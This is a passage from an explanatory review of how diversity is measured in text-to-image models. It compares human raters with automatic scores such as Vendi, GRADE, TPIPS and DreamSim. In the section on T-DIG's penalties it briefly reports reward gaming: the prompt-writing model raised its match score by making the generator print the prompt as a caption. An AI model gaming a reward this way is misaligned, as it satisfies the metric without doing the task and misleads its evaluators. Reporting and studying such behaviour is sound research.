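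Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, as no other model was significantly more varied than either. DALL-E 3 beat Imagen 2.5 but none of the others. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 didn't beat any model. Albuquerque and colleagues see this as a sign that newer models are becoming more diverse.

That conclusion rests on only five models, three of them from the company that ran the test. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined images of ten kinds of thing in 16 countries and found instead that geographical diversity tended to fall in newer diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored highest overall and FLUX.1 lowest, although the differences were modest. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right. For example, a model might vary the colour of apples but make every house look equally well kept.

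### Using the test on a reward-tuned model

None of the comparisons paired a model with its own reward-tuned version. The five generators differ in design and training data as well as in any tuning they received, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reward fine-tuning on variety. Researchers could easily adapt the test to measure that effect by putting the base model's images in one set and the tuned model's in the other.

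The prompts would need more work. The researchers told Gemini to leave out anything involving people, so the prompts can't be used to test for repeated faces, one of the most common complaints about tuned models. The prompts are also very simple, like "An image of an apple", which leaves almost everything open. The ImageReFL study's captions often fixed the style and subject. Results from simple prompts may not predict how much variety is left when a prompt is more detailed.

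The raters didn't judge image quality, so the bias against poor-quality sets that Tevet and Berant noticed could have affected their answers. Counting may reduce this bias, because a green apple counts as green even in a poor image, but nobody has tested this. The researchers used an automatic score called Gecko to check whether images matched their prompts. Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all averaged 0.9591 out of 1. This suggests that Imagen 3 didn't gain its extra variety by ignoring the prompts, though scores this high may mean the prompts were too easy to separate the models.

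Average counts could also be used to estimate how much variety fine-tuning removes. The earlier studies lack such an estimate, and a win rate can't provide one. If the base model averaged 6.7 colours in a set of eight and the tuned model 3.6, the table of expected counts would suggest that the number of equally common colours fell from about 20 to about four. Albuquerque and colleagues collected counts for every set but ranked the models by wins alone.

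## How often automatic diversity scores agree with raters

Albuquerque and colleagues also checked how often the Vendi Score, an automatic diversity measure, matched their raters' choice of set.

The Vendi Score was correct on a pair of sets if it was higher for the set that raters had called more diverse. The comparison left out pairs that raters had called equally diverse, so guessing would be right half the time.

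The Vendi Score depends on the network that turns images into features, so the researchers tried several. Inception and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained to classify photographs, and DINOv2, trained without labels, took only images as input. CLIP and PaLI also took in text, such as a question about the attribute. Because PaLI can answer questions about images, the researchers also ran a test without the Vendi Score, counting how many different one-word answers PaLI gave for a set.

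On the five generators' images, the scores agreed with raters about 65% of the time, with no significant difference between the features. Agreement rose to about 80% when the researchers kept only the pairs whose counts differed by more than four, such as a set with one colour of apple and a set with six. Those pairs made up about 24% of the data. If the other 76% had been scored at the same rate as everything else, the overall figure would have been higher, so agreement there must have been only about 60%. (The paper's closing discussion gives the 80% figure without mentioning that it applies to the easier pairs.)

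Disagreement between raters probably explains little of the mismatch, because they agreed closely with each other. More likely, the mismatch arose because raters judged one attribute while most of the features reflect the whole picture. Eight green apples on eight different tables could get a high Vendi Score, but a rater asked about colour would count only one colour. The 65% may understate how well the score would match people asked about variety in general, as raters were in the studies of Annealed Importance Guidance and ImageReFL.

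### Why the golden set favoured different features

The researchers had fixed the right answers for the golden set in advance. ViT did best on this set, and PaLI's one-word answers came second. Inception did poorly on it but had the highest accuracy on the generators' own images.

The golden set is hard because one attribute varies while another stays the same. To rank roses in eight colours above eight kinds of red flower, a score has to respond to colour and ignore the kind of flower. Inception was trained to distinguish kinds of object, so it is badly suited to this. In the generators' images, low diversity usually meant that a model had made nearly the same picture repeatedly. Inception can detect that easily because it doesn't have to separate one attribute from the others.

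A badly collapsed reward-tuned model also produces near-copies, so the results on real images are the better guide to how a score would perform on it. But a tuned model might give every fisherman the same face while still varying the setting. That case is more like the golden set, and a score that works well on near-copies could miss the repeated faces.

The choice of network also affects how much a change of style adds to the diversity score. Ibarrola and Grace (2024), in *Measuring Diversity in Co-Creative Image Generation*, used Stable Diffusion to make sets of pictures of five subjects, including a dog and a canoe. One set put the subject in absurd places, and another kept it in one ordinary place but varied the artistic style. They measured the spread of the images' features with a form of entropy that sums the logarithms of the 20 largest variances. The two sets scored about equally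 with Inception features, but the set with absurd places scored clearly higher with CLIP features.

If reward fine-tuning made every picture glossy but left the subjects and settings unchanged, diversity scores based on Inception would probably fall more than those based on CLIP. Ibarrola and Grace were still designing a study to test which network's scores better match people's judgments, and they thought deciding what to ask people was a key difficulty.

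### Why telling the network the attribute didn't help

Since raters did much better once they knew the attribute, one might expect the same of a network that reads text. Albuquerque and colleagues tested this by pairing each image with one of four questions:

- What is the [attribute] of the [object]?
- What is the [attribute]?
- What is the [object]?
- Where is the Eiffel Tower?

The two relevant questions gave no consistent advantage, even over the one about the Eiffel Tower. The researchers conclude that the features depended mostly on the image and very little on the text. This result covers only these networks, and features that depend more on the question might do better. Khanuja and colleagues, for example, use TPIPS, a similarity measure that takes the name of a visual aspect, such as lighting or pose, as input.

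### Ties and rankings

Leaving out ties makes the test easier, because it doesn't check whether equally varied sets get similar scores. The researchers separately checked whether the two Vendi Scores were closer together for pairs that raters had called equal. They reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen tied pair has a smaller gap in scores than a randomly chosen untied pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and no features reached 0.6. A small gap in Vendi Scores is therefore poor evidence that a method has restored a tuned model's variety to the level of its base model.

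The scores did better at ranking whole models. The table shows which model was significantly more diverse in four of the comparisons:

| Comparison | Raters | Vendi Score, Inception | Vendi Score, PaLI with attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 and Imagen 2.5 | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 |
| DALL-E 3 and Muse 2.2 | Neither | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 |
| Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 | Neither | Imagen 3 | Neither |
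| Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5 | Neither | Neither | Muse 2.2 |

Neither version of the Vendi Score reversed a result from the raters, but both found differences that the raters' votes did not establish. The test for the votes counted only the concepts each model won, whereas the test for the score (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) also used the size of each difference. The second test can find a significant result where the first can't, even with equally good data, so these findings don't show that the score is more sensitive than people.

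A score that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank models correctly because many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose raters would choose one model's set 70% of the time, and the score agrees with them in 65% of cases whichever set they choose. The score then favours that model in

$$0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.56$$

or 56% of comparisons. Over hundreds of comparisons, 56% is enough to show which model is ahead, but it makes a clear lead look like a narrow one. And if a score consistently misses something, such as a repeated face, more comparisons won't correct it.

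### Modelling how people look through a grid

Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, wanted a score for how useful a grid is to someone looking for ideas. They borrowed from research on search engines, which rates a page of results by imagining a person who reads down it and may stop at any point. Their simplest score, rank-biased precision (RBP), is

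$$\mathrm{RBP} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i)\,\gamma^{\,i-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image the person looks at, $f(x_i)$ is its relevance and $\gamma$ is the chance of going on to the next image. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so the person reaches the last image in a grid of eight about 48% of the time. They estimated relevance by comparing each image's Inception features with those of an example known to suit the prompt.

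People don't always look at a grid from left to right, so the researchers used a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict which images would attract attention first. They drew 100 likely viewing orders for each grid and averaged the scores. A second score, expected reciprocal rank (ERR), also accounts for viewers who stop once they find a satisfying image.

To reward novelty and variety, they multiply each image's relevance by

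$$\eta_i = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

so an image counts for less if it resembles any image the person has already seen. Suppose four pictures of a fisherman each have a relevance of 0.8. Without the discount, their RBP is 2.75 whether or not the pictures are alike. With it, four wholly dissimilar pictures still score 2.75, but four identical ones score only 0.8, because the last three add nothing.

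### What novelty added to the agreement

The researchers compared three unnamed generators, called A, B and B′ (a smaller version of B). They used 500 prompts from each of three sources: short captions, long descriptions and prompts that people had entered in a demo. Annotators saw two grids of eight images and imagined that each grid was a different designer's sketches of ideas for a presentation. They chose the sketches they would rather show their colleagues. Three annotators judged each pair of grids, for a total of 13,500 judgments.

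The agreement figures cover only the prompts on which all three annotators gave the same answer, which are presumably easier than the rest. For A against B′, the one comparison in which every version of the new scores agreed significantly with people on all three sources, the results were:

| Source of prompts | RBP | RBP with novelty | ERR | ERR with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 55.3% | 61.2% | 55.4% | 60.4% |
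| Long descriptions | 64.1% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 60.8% |
| People's own prompts | 60.2% | 60.7% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Novelty raised agreement with raters by five or six points on short captions, but it lowered RBP's agreement by about five points on long descriptions. Across all nine combinations of generators and prompts, it added an average of 0.1 points to RBP's agreement and 1.5 points to ERR's. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that including novelty and variety improves agreement with people. That seems right for ERR, though the gain is small, but RBP's gains and losses almost cancel out.

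They also compared the average scores of preferred and rejected grids. Their scores were always better for the preferred grids, though sometimes only by 98.72 to 98.71. Fréchet Inception Distance was better for the rejected grids in two of the three comparisons on long descriptions.

### Preferring a grid and finding it varied

None of these votes was about variety, so low agreement with them doesn't show that a diversity score misjudged how varied the grids were. An annotator could choose a grid because its images fitted the prompt better or looked more finished.

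The study included a plain diversity score based on the average similarity between all the images in a grid. It agreed with annotators in 42% to 53% of cases, depending on the comparison, but the agreement was never statistically significant. Even a perfect measure of diversity might do no better if people chose mainly by relevance. In the first ImageReFL configuration, for example, annotators found ImageReFL's rows more diverse but no more appealing. A score that always picked the more diverse row would have agreed poorly with votes on appeal.

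(The direction of the plain diversity score is also uncertain. The paper defines it as average similarity, which is higher for less varied grids, and doesn't say whether the researchers reversed it before comparing it with the votes.)

Preference votes are still useful for deciding whether variety makes a grid more helpful, but not for testing whether a score measures variety.

### GRADE: labelling images and measuring the spread

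*GRADE* avoids comparing features by naming what is in each picture:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that reads text and images, writes six prompts that mention a concept but leave its attributes open. Three are ordinary ("a cookie in a bakery") and three are strange ("a cookie in a volcano crater").
2. GPT-4o then writes questions about the concept, such as what shape the cookie is, and lists possible answers.
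3. The generator makes 100 images for each prompt, and GPT-4o chooses an answer for each image.
4. The program calculates how evenly the answers are spread.

If a share $p_v$ of the images has answer $v$, and the list $V$ has $|V|$ possible answers, the score is

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v}{\log_2 |V|}$$

The measure is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. For seven red apples and one green one, its numerator is 0.54, the base-2 logarithm of 1.46. The Vendi Score for the same set is 1.46 when apples of one colour count as identical.

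The denominator makes the score depend on how many answers are on the list. Those apples score 0.54 with two possible colours but 0.18 with eight. This doesn't matter when comparing a tuned model with its base model on the same list, but it makes scores for different attributes hard to compare.

None of the 12 generators tested had an average GRADE diversity score above 0.64. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.64, SDXL 0.59 and FLUX.1-dev 0.47. FLUX.1-dev drew round cookies 98.3% of the time. Models that more often failed to draw the requested concept tended to have higher diversity scores, even though GRADE discards answers that don't fit its list of possible answers. Reward fine-tuning often improves how well images match prompts, so this link could matter for tuned models too. But the 12 models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what causes the link.

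### What "over 90% human agreement" means for GRADE

The abstract of *GRADE* reports over 90% agreement with human evaluation, but that figure measures agreement on labels for single images, so it is not comparable to the Vendi Score's 65%. Three workers labeled each image, and GPT-4o's answer matched the majority's for 90.2% of 1,000 images from all 12 generators and for 92.8% of 1,800 images of cakes from three of them. The workers did not compare sets or say which one was more varied.

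Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate diversity score. Suppose a collapsed model makes only round cakes, the list contains just "round" and "square", and GPT-4o wrongly labels one cake in ten square. Then 90% of the labels are correct, but the score is 0.47 instead of 0. Mistakes can also hide variety, for instance if GPT-4o labels every oval cake round.

The closest test of this approach against votes on sets is the DeepMind study's count of PaLI's one-word answers. It was cruder, with no list of answers and no measure of how evenly they were spread. It came second on the golden set but did no better than ordinary features on the generators' images. GPT-4o might label images more accurately than PaLI, and the DeepMind annotations would be a good way to test whether that leads to better choices between sets.

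GRADE also reports that its measure correlates only weakly with Fréchet Inception Distance and Recall, and argues that those scores miss differences in meaning. For this comparison, it replaces entropy with the distance between the generated images' labels and those of real images. A lower distance and a higher Recall are both better, so the small negative correlations with Recall using CLIP features (−0.15 to −0.20) point towards weak agreement. However, with 50 concept-attribute pairs for each generator, correlations that small are hard to distinguish from zero.

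Diversity scores also depend on sample size. *Composing People Together* (2026) calculates diversity from five images per prompt. If a model used eight values of an attribute equally often, GRADE's formula would give an average of about 0.62 for sets of five, although the model's true score is 1. Two models can still be compared at the same sample size, but a score from five images can't be compared with one from 600.

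### DreamSim and DINO in newer papers

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also reflects layout, pose and content. Both use features calibrated to human judgments of how similar images are.

A good measure of similarity between two images may not give a good measure of variety in a whole set. *FoMo* (2026) shows how closely people can agree with a measure of similarity. Its 30 participants ranked variants of an image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.970 with how late each variant had branched off during denoising. To measure the variety of a set, researchers would still have to combine the similarities of many pairs into one number. When Tevet and Berant averaged people's ratings of pairs of replies, the averages tracked the known variety of the sets less closely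 than ratings of whole sets did.

Raters' votes on image sets give DINO distances slightly more support. DINOv2 was among the best features in the DeepMind study when the difference in counts was large. Earlier work cited in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* recommends DINOv2 over Inception because Inception features match human judgments of modern generators poorly. On the DeepMind comparisons, however, Inception did at least as well as DINOv2. The two results needn't conflict, since judging the quality of a generator's images is a different task from choosing the more varied set.

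Agreement between DINO and DreamSim is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses both, and its version of DreamSim is a DINO network further trained on human judgments, so the two may miss the same differences between images. The paper's DINO score compares image patches, so its values can't be compared directly with those from a paper that uses one set of features for the whole image.

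### Asking a vision-language model to judge

Albuquerque and colleagues also had three versions of Gemini judge the golden set. They named the attribute in the instruction, asked for a count in each set and allowed the answer that the sets were equally diverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, ahead of the human raters, who had matched the answer key 77.9% of the time. People and Gemini did about equally well on most concepts, and the difference came mainly from architectural styles, which many people would find hard to tell apart.

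This is promising because Gemini can recognise a tie, which the Vendi Scores could hardly do. But the researchers report these results only for the golden set, where each set was meant to contain either one value or eight. The features that did best there had no advantage on real outputs, and the same could happen with Gemini. Their instruction to Gemini also names the model that made each set. Leaving the names out would be safer when comparing real generators, in case Gemini favours one.

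### How large a difference a score needs

In the DeepMind data, an automatic score was fairly reliable only when raters counted at least four or five more values in one set of eight than in the other. The expected counts for a model that uses its colours equally often show how severe the diversity loss has to be:

| Colours before and after fine-tuning | Average counts in eight images | Difference |
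|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 6.7 and 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 20 to 2 | 6.7 and 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 to 1 | 5.3 and 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 to 4 | 6.7 and 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 to 1 | 3.6 and 1.0 | 2.6 |

A model could lose four fifths of its colours and still usually not reach the range where agreement was about 80%. The last row probably understates how well the scores would work in practice, because a fully collapsed model also repeats the pose and background, which makes the loss easier to detect.

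Even when the difference between two image sets was large, the score was wrong about one pair in five, so comparing models with it takes many prompts. If raters would choose the base model for every prompt and the score is right 80% of the time, about 20 prompts give a good chance of a statistically significant result. If the score is right 60% of the time, it takes about 200. Both figures assume that mistakes on different prompts are independent.

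An automatic score can therefore replace raters for testing whether fine-tuning caused severe collapse across many prompts. It is much less suitable for choosing between two remedies that both restore some variety, or for showing that a remedy restored all of it. The agreement rates also come from generators that, as far as the DeepMind paper reports, were not trained to raise the score being tested. They don't apply to a model trained on that score, as DiverseGRPO was on DreamSim.

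## T-DIG: rating variation along an attribute the user asked for

In their T-DIG system, Khanuja and colleagues keep the image generator frozen and train a language model to write several prompts for it. They reward the language model when the resulting set of images is varied. The user decides what should vary. For example, someone who gets four fishermen in identical boats can ask for "different boats", and T-DIG might write prompts for a rowing boat, a trawler, a canoe and a raft.

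Raters in the study score how much a set of images varies in a respect that a user asked for, and the study compares these scores with general diversity scores for the same methods. It involves no fine-tuning of the generator, so it can't show whether reward fine-tuning reduces variety. In Google DeepMind's study, raters also judged one named attribute at a time, but the researchers and Gemini chose the attributes.

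People seem to think about variety in terms of attributes without much prompting. Participants in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), a study of an earlier tool, described diversity this way. One complained that a set of building pictures showed few architectural styles.

### TPIPS: similarity in a named respect

To reward variety in boats, T-DIG needs a measure that depends on the boats and not the weather. It uses TPIPS, which was trained on human judgments (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*). DreamSim gives a pair of images a single distance, whereas TPIPS can rate the same pair as similar in pose but different in lighting.

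The judgments came from an odd-one-out task with three images. A language model wrote three versions of a prompt so that a different image would stand out on each attribute. For a dog in a park, for example, the first dog might be lying down while the others sat, the second image might have an overcast sky, and the third might have autumn trees. Annotators saw the three images with a list of attributes and dragged each attribute onto the image that differed most in that respect, or into a "can't tell" box. Five people judged each combination of images and attribute, giving about a million votes in total.

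TPIPS has to give a similarity for two images, but the votes concern three. Wang and colleagues connect them by assuming that an image is likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar. If $s_{12}$ is the similarity of images 1 and 2 in the named respect, the probability that people pick image 3 is

$$p_3 = \frac{e^{s_{12}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}+e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. With $\tau = 0.2$, a similarity of 0.9 between the first two images and 0.5 for the other pairs gives image 3 a 79% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the votes.

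On new sets of three images, DreamSim's choice matched a randomly chosen annotator's 50.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's did 58.4% of the time, and TPIPS's did about 65% of the time. Random guessing would match 33.3% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other 67.5% of the time, which is close to TPIPS's rate, but a measure can exceed that. For example, if four annotators in five pick the same image, two random votes match 68% of the time, while a measure that always picks the majority's image matches 80% of votes.

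TPIPS did worse on the outputs of 17 other image-editing and 3D algorithms, where it fell 10 points short of the agreement between people. It also can't fully separate an attribute from the subject of the picture. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

### One reward for a whole set

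T-DIG computes the TPIPS similarity of every pair of images in the requested respect, then puts the results into the Vendi Score from Friedman and Dieng. For a set of $K$ images, the variety score is

$$D = \frac{VS - 1}{K - 1}$$

which is 0 if the images are all alike in that respect and 1 if they are all completely dissimilar. Four images that form two identical pairs have a Vendi Score of 2, so they get 1/3.

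T-DIG trains with GRPO, which here compares whole sets. For each prompt and attribute, the language model writes eight alternative sets of four prompts, and the generator makes all 32 images. T-DIG gives each set a single reward, whereas DiverseGRPO rewards each image separately, even though its cluster bonus also depends on a group of images.

All 32 images start from the same noise, so the variety that T-DIG adds comes only from differences between the prompts. A collapsed generator would still make nearly the same picture for any one of those prompts, whatever the seed.

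### What each penalty prevents

Rewarding variety alone went badly wrong. In a test with FLUX.2 [klein], a fast generator from Black Forest Labs, the variety score nearly doubled but the images stopped following the user's prompt. Khanuja and colleagues therefore added three penalties, one at a time:

| Reward | Variety in the requested respect | Match with the user's prompt (VQAScore) | HPSv3 (preference) | Words per prompt |
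|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Variety only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| + match penalty | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| + length penalty | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| + preference penalty | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

The match penalty uses VQAScore, a network's estimate of the probability that an image shows what the prompt describes. An image is penalized only if it scores below the average of the generator's ordinary images for the same prompt. If that average is 0.90, and three images in a set reach it but the fourth scores 0.70, the mean shortfall is 0.05. The penalty has a weight of 2, so the set loses 0.10. Straying from the prompt this far improves the set's overall score only if it raises the variety score by more than 0.10.

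With this penalty in place, the language model began writing very long prompts. These changed things the user hadn't asked about, and some generators would have cut the prompts short. The length penalty applies only when a prompt is more than 20 words longer than the user's.

The language model then raised the match score (VQAScore) another way, by having the generator print the user's prompt as a caption inside the picture. These pictures were worse, and the reward model HPSv3 gives them lower scores. The third penalty therefore applies when an image's HPSv3 score falls below the generator's usual level for that prompt. HPSv3 serves here as a minimum standard, whereas ordinary reward fine-tuning pushes such a score as high as it can.

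Adding all the penalties removed more than half of the gain from the variety-only reward. Even with the full reward, longer training led to extra people and too much detail in the pictures.

### Where the requests came from

For the human study, participants first used T-DIG themselves. They typed a prompt, looked at what the generator made by default and wrote what they wanted to vary. One asked for different seasons around a mountain cabin, and another for different shoes on a snail. The result was 405 pairs of a prompt and an attribute from 58 participants, covering four generators. (Each participant was supposed to make five sets. It takes 81 sessions of five to reach 405, so some people probably took part more than once.)

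People wrote their requests after seeing the default images, so they probably tended to name attributes that had varied too little. This puts ordinary sampling at a disadvantage, and its low ratings don't show how little a generator varies along a typical attribute. But the requests are useful for finding out which attributes have become uniform. A study of a reward-tuned model could collect attributes this way rather than have researchers guess them, as long as some participants saw the base model's images instead. Otherwise the list would favour attributes on which the tuned model happens to vary little.

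### How the raters scored the sets

A separate group of raters saw the prompt, the requested attribute and two sets of four images. One set came from T-DIG and the other from one of four alternatives:

- ordinary sampling, which uses the same prompt with four seeds
- CADS, which disturbs the prompt's influence early in the denoising process
- Scaling Group Inference, by Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, which here made 128 candidates and kept four that fit the prompt and differ from one another
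- untrained T-DIG, in which the same language model gets the same instructions without the training

Raters scored each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varied along the requested attribute and on how well it matched the prompt. They could also mark a request as not applicable. Three people rated each pair of sets, for a total of 1,215 screens showing two sets each. This is consistent with the paper's total of about 2,400 ratings.

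By majority vote, raters found T-DIG's set more varied in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on the alternative and the generator. Khanuja and colleagues don't break this range down. Their detailed results use a stricter standard, which counts a win only if T-DIG's set was more varied and also matched the prompt at least as well:

| T-DIG compared with | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2 [klein] |
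|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 68.0% | 82.6% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Scaling Group Inference | 76.0% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 69.6% |
| CADS | 80.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| Untrained T-DIG | 58.3% | 52.6% | 50.0% | 47.6% |

A figure below 50% doesn't mean that T-DIG lost, because the remaining cases include ties and split votes. In the 42.9% cell, T-DIG was more varied at least 64% of the time, so in at least a fifth of cases it was more varied but did not meet the stricter standard.

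The cells contain too few pairs to compare reliably. Each prompt-attribute pair was used with only one alternative, so the 405 pairs give about 25 per cell, and one changed result moves a cell by about four points. The 95% interval for a result of 68.0% runs from roughly 48% to 83%. Averages across the generators are more reliable. They are between 61% and 69% against the first three alternatives, but only 52% against untrained T-DIG.

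That last comparison is the fairest, because the other three methods never received the user's request. Asking a language model for four different boats already provides much of the benefit, but training further raised the average ratings for variation on every generator.

### General and requested variation

*CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful alternative for understanding what diversity scores measure. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, then reduces the noise as the image takes shape. With the settings used here, noise completely replaces the prompt for the first 10% of the process and is gone by 40%. This allows more variation while the composition is forming, but nothing directs that variation towards boats or any other attribute.

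Sadat and colleagues measured the effect with general scores. On Stable Diffusion, for example, CADS raised the Vendi Score from 4.80 to 6.41. Khanuja and colleagues could separate general variation from the kind a user had asked for, by computing the same variety score with three sets of features. TPIPS takes the requested attribute into account, while DINO and DreamSim don't. Each cell gives the score for CADS and then for T-DIG at full strength:

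| Generator | Requested respect (TPIPS) | General (DINO) | General (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.293 / 0.379 | 0.502 / 0.542 | 0.540 / 0.452 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.284 / 0.346 | 0.516 / 0.561 | 0.520 / 0.469 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.298 / 0.359 | 0.524 / 0.505 | 0.560 / 0.488 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.276 / 0.395 | 0.506 / 0.531 | 0.478 / 0.491 |

The two methods score about the same on DINO, and CADS scores higher on DreamSim for three of the four generators. T-DIG scores higher on all four for variation in the attribute the user asked for. A set of fisherman images from CADS might vary in weather, pose and viewpoint, and so get a high DINO score, even though the boat is the same in every image.

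Similarly, a fix for diversity loss could return a reward-tuned model's DINO score to the base model's level without restoring the variety a user wants.

Raters gave CADS average scores of 3.9 to 5.1 for variation in the requested attribute, compared with 7.4 to 8.3 for T-DIG. Nobody asked them how varied the sets were overall, so the claim that CADS's sets vary about as much as T-DIG's in general depends only on DINO and DreamSim. A second question on the same screen would have tested that claim.

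### Checking TPIPS against the raters

T-DIG has the same circularity as DiverseGRPO, since TPIPS supplies the training reward and is also the main measure of success. The raters are the independent check. If the language model had merely learned to exploit TPIPS, training should have done little for people's scores. In this table, the ranges run across the four generators:

| Method | Gain in TPIPS variety over ordinary sampling | Average human rating of variation (out of 10) |
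|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 2.4–3.9 |
| Scaling Group Inference | 0.03–0.05 | 3.2–5.1 |
| CADS | 0.08–0.17 | 3.9–5.1 |
| Untrained T-DIG | 0.08–0.14 | 5.6–6.9 |
| T-DIG at half strength | 0.15–0.24 | 7.4–8.3 |

Raters saw more variation after training, so most of the gain is probably real. But they scored untrained T-DIG higher than CADS on every generator, whereas the two have about the same TPIPS scores.

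One possible reason is the weakness that Wang and colleagues found with the ducks. CADS changes many things at once, and if TPIPS can't isolate the boat from the rest of the picture, CADS's score will partly reflect changes in the weather. In that case, the real gap in requested variation is wider than the TPIPS scores suggest. Lower image quality may also have lowered CADS's ratings for variation, since CADS reduced HPSv3 scores by 14% to 24%. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

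The raters also saw a different version of T-DIG from the one behind the headline result, which is that T-DIG raises variety to 2.3 times the level of ordinary sampling. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how strongly the training affects the language model. Raters judged sets made at 0.5, but the headline result comes from sets made at 1. This probably matters little for variety, because the average at 0.5 is also about 2.3 times the level of ordinary sampling.

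The multiple makes the increase sound larger than it is because it is calculated after subtracting 1 from the Vendi Score. The effective number of distinct images in a set of four rose by 40%, from about 1.5 to 2.1.

Ratings from 1 to 10 show the size of a difference, unlike the votes in most of the earlier studies. But these ratings are partly comparative, because every alternative appeared next to a set from trained T-DIG, and a moderately varied set may look worse beside a very varied one. The paper also doesn't report how closely the three raters agreed.

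### What users noticed

The people who wrote the requests also commented on their results, and some of their complaints would be hard to detect with a general diversity score. One wanted different styles of yukata, a light kimono, and got yukatas that differed mainly in colour. Another asked for different ethnicities and noticed that two of the four women were Asian. A third got the changes they wanted in clothing and expression, but hair colour, a crucial part of their prompt, changed as well. That change would probably have raised a DINO diversity score.

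Camera angle was the most frequent failure. One participant edited the images, generated new ones and rewrote the prompt, but the angle still barely changed. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt can't fix this, and suggest training the generator together with the language model.
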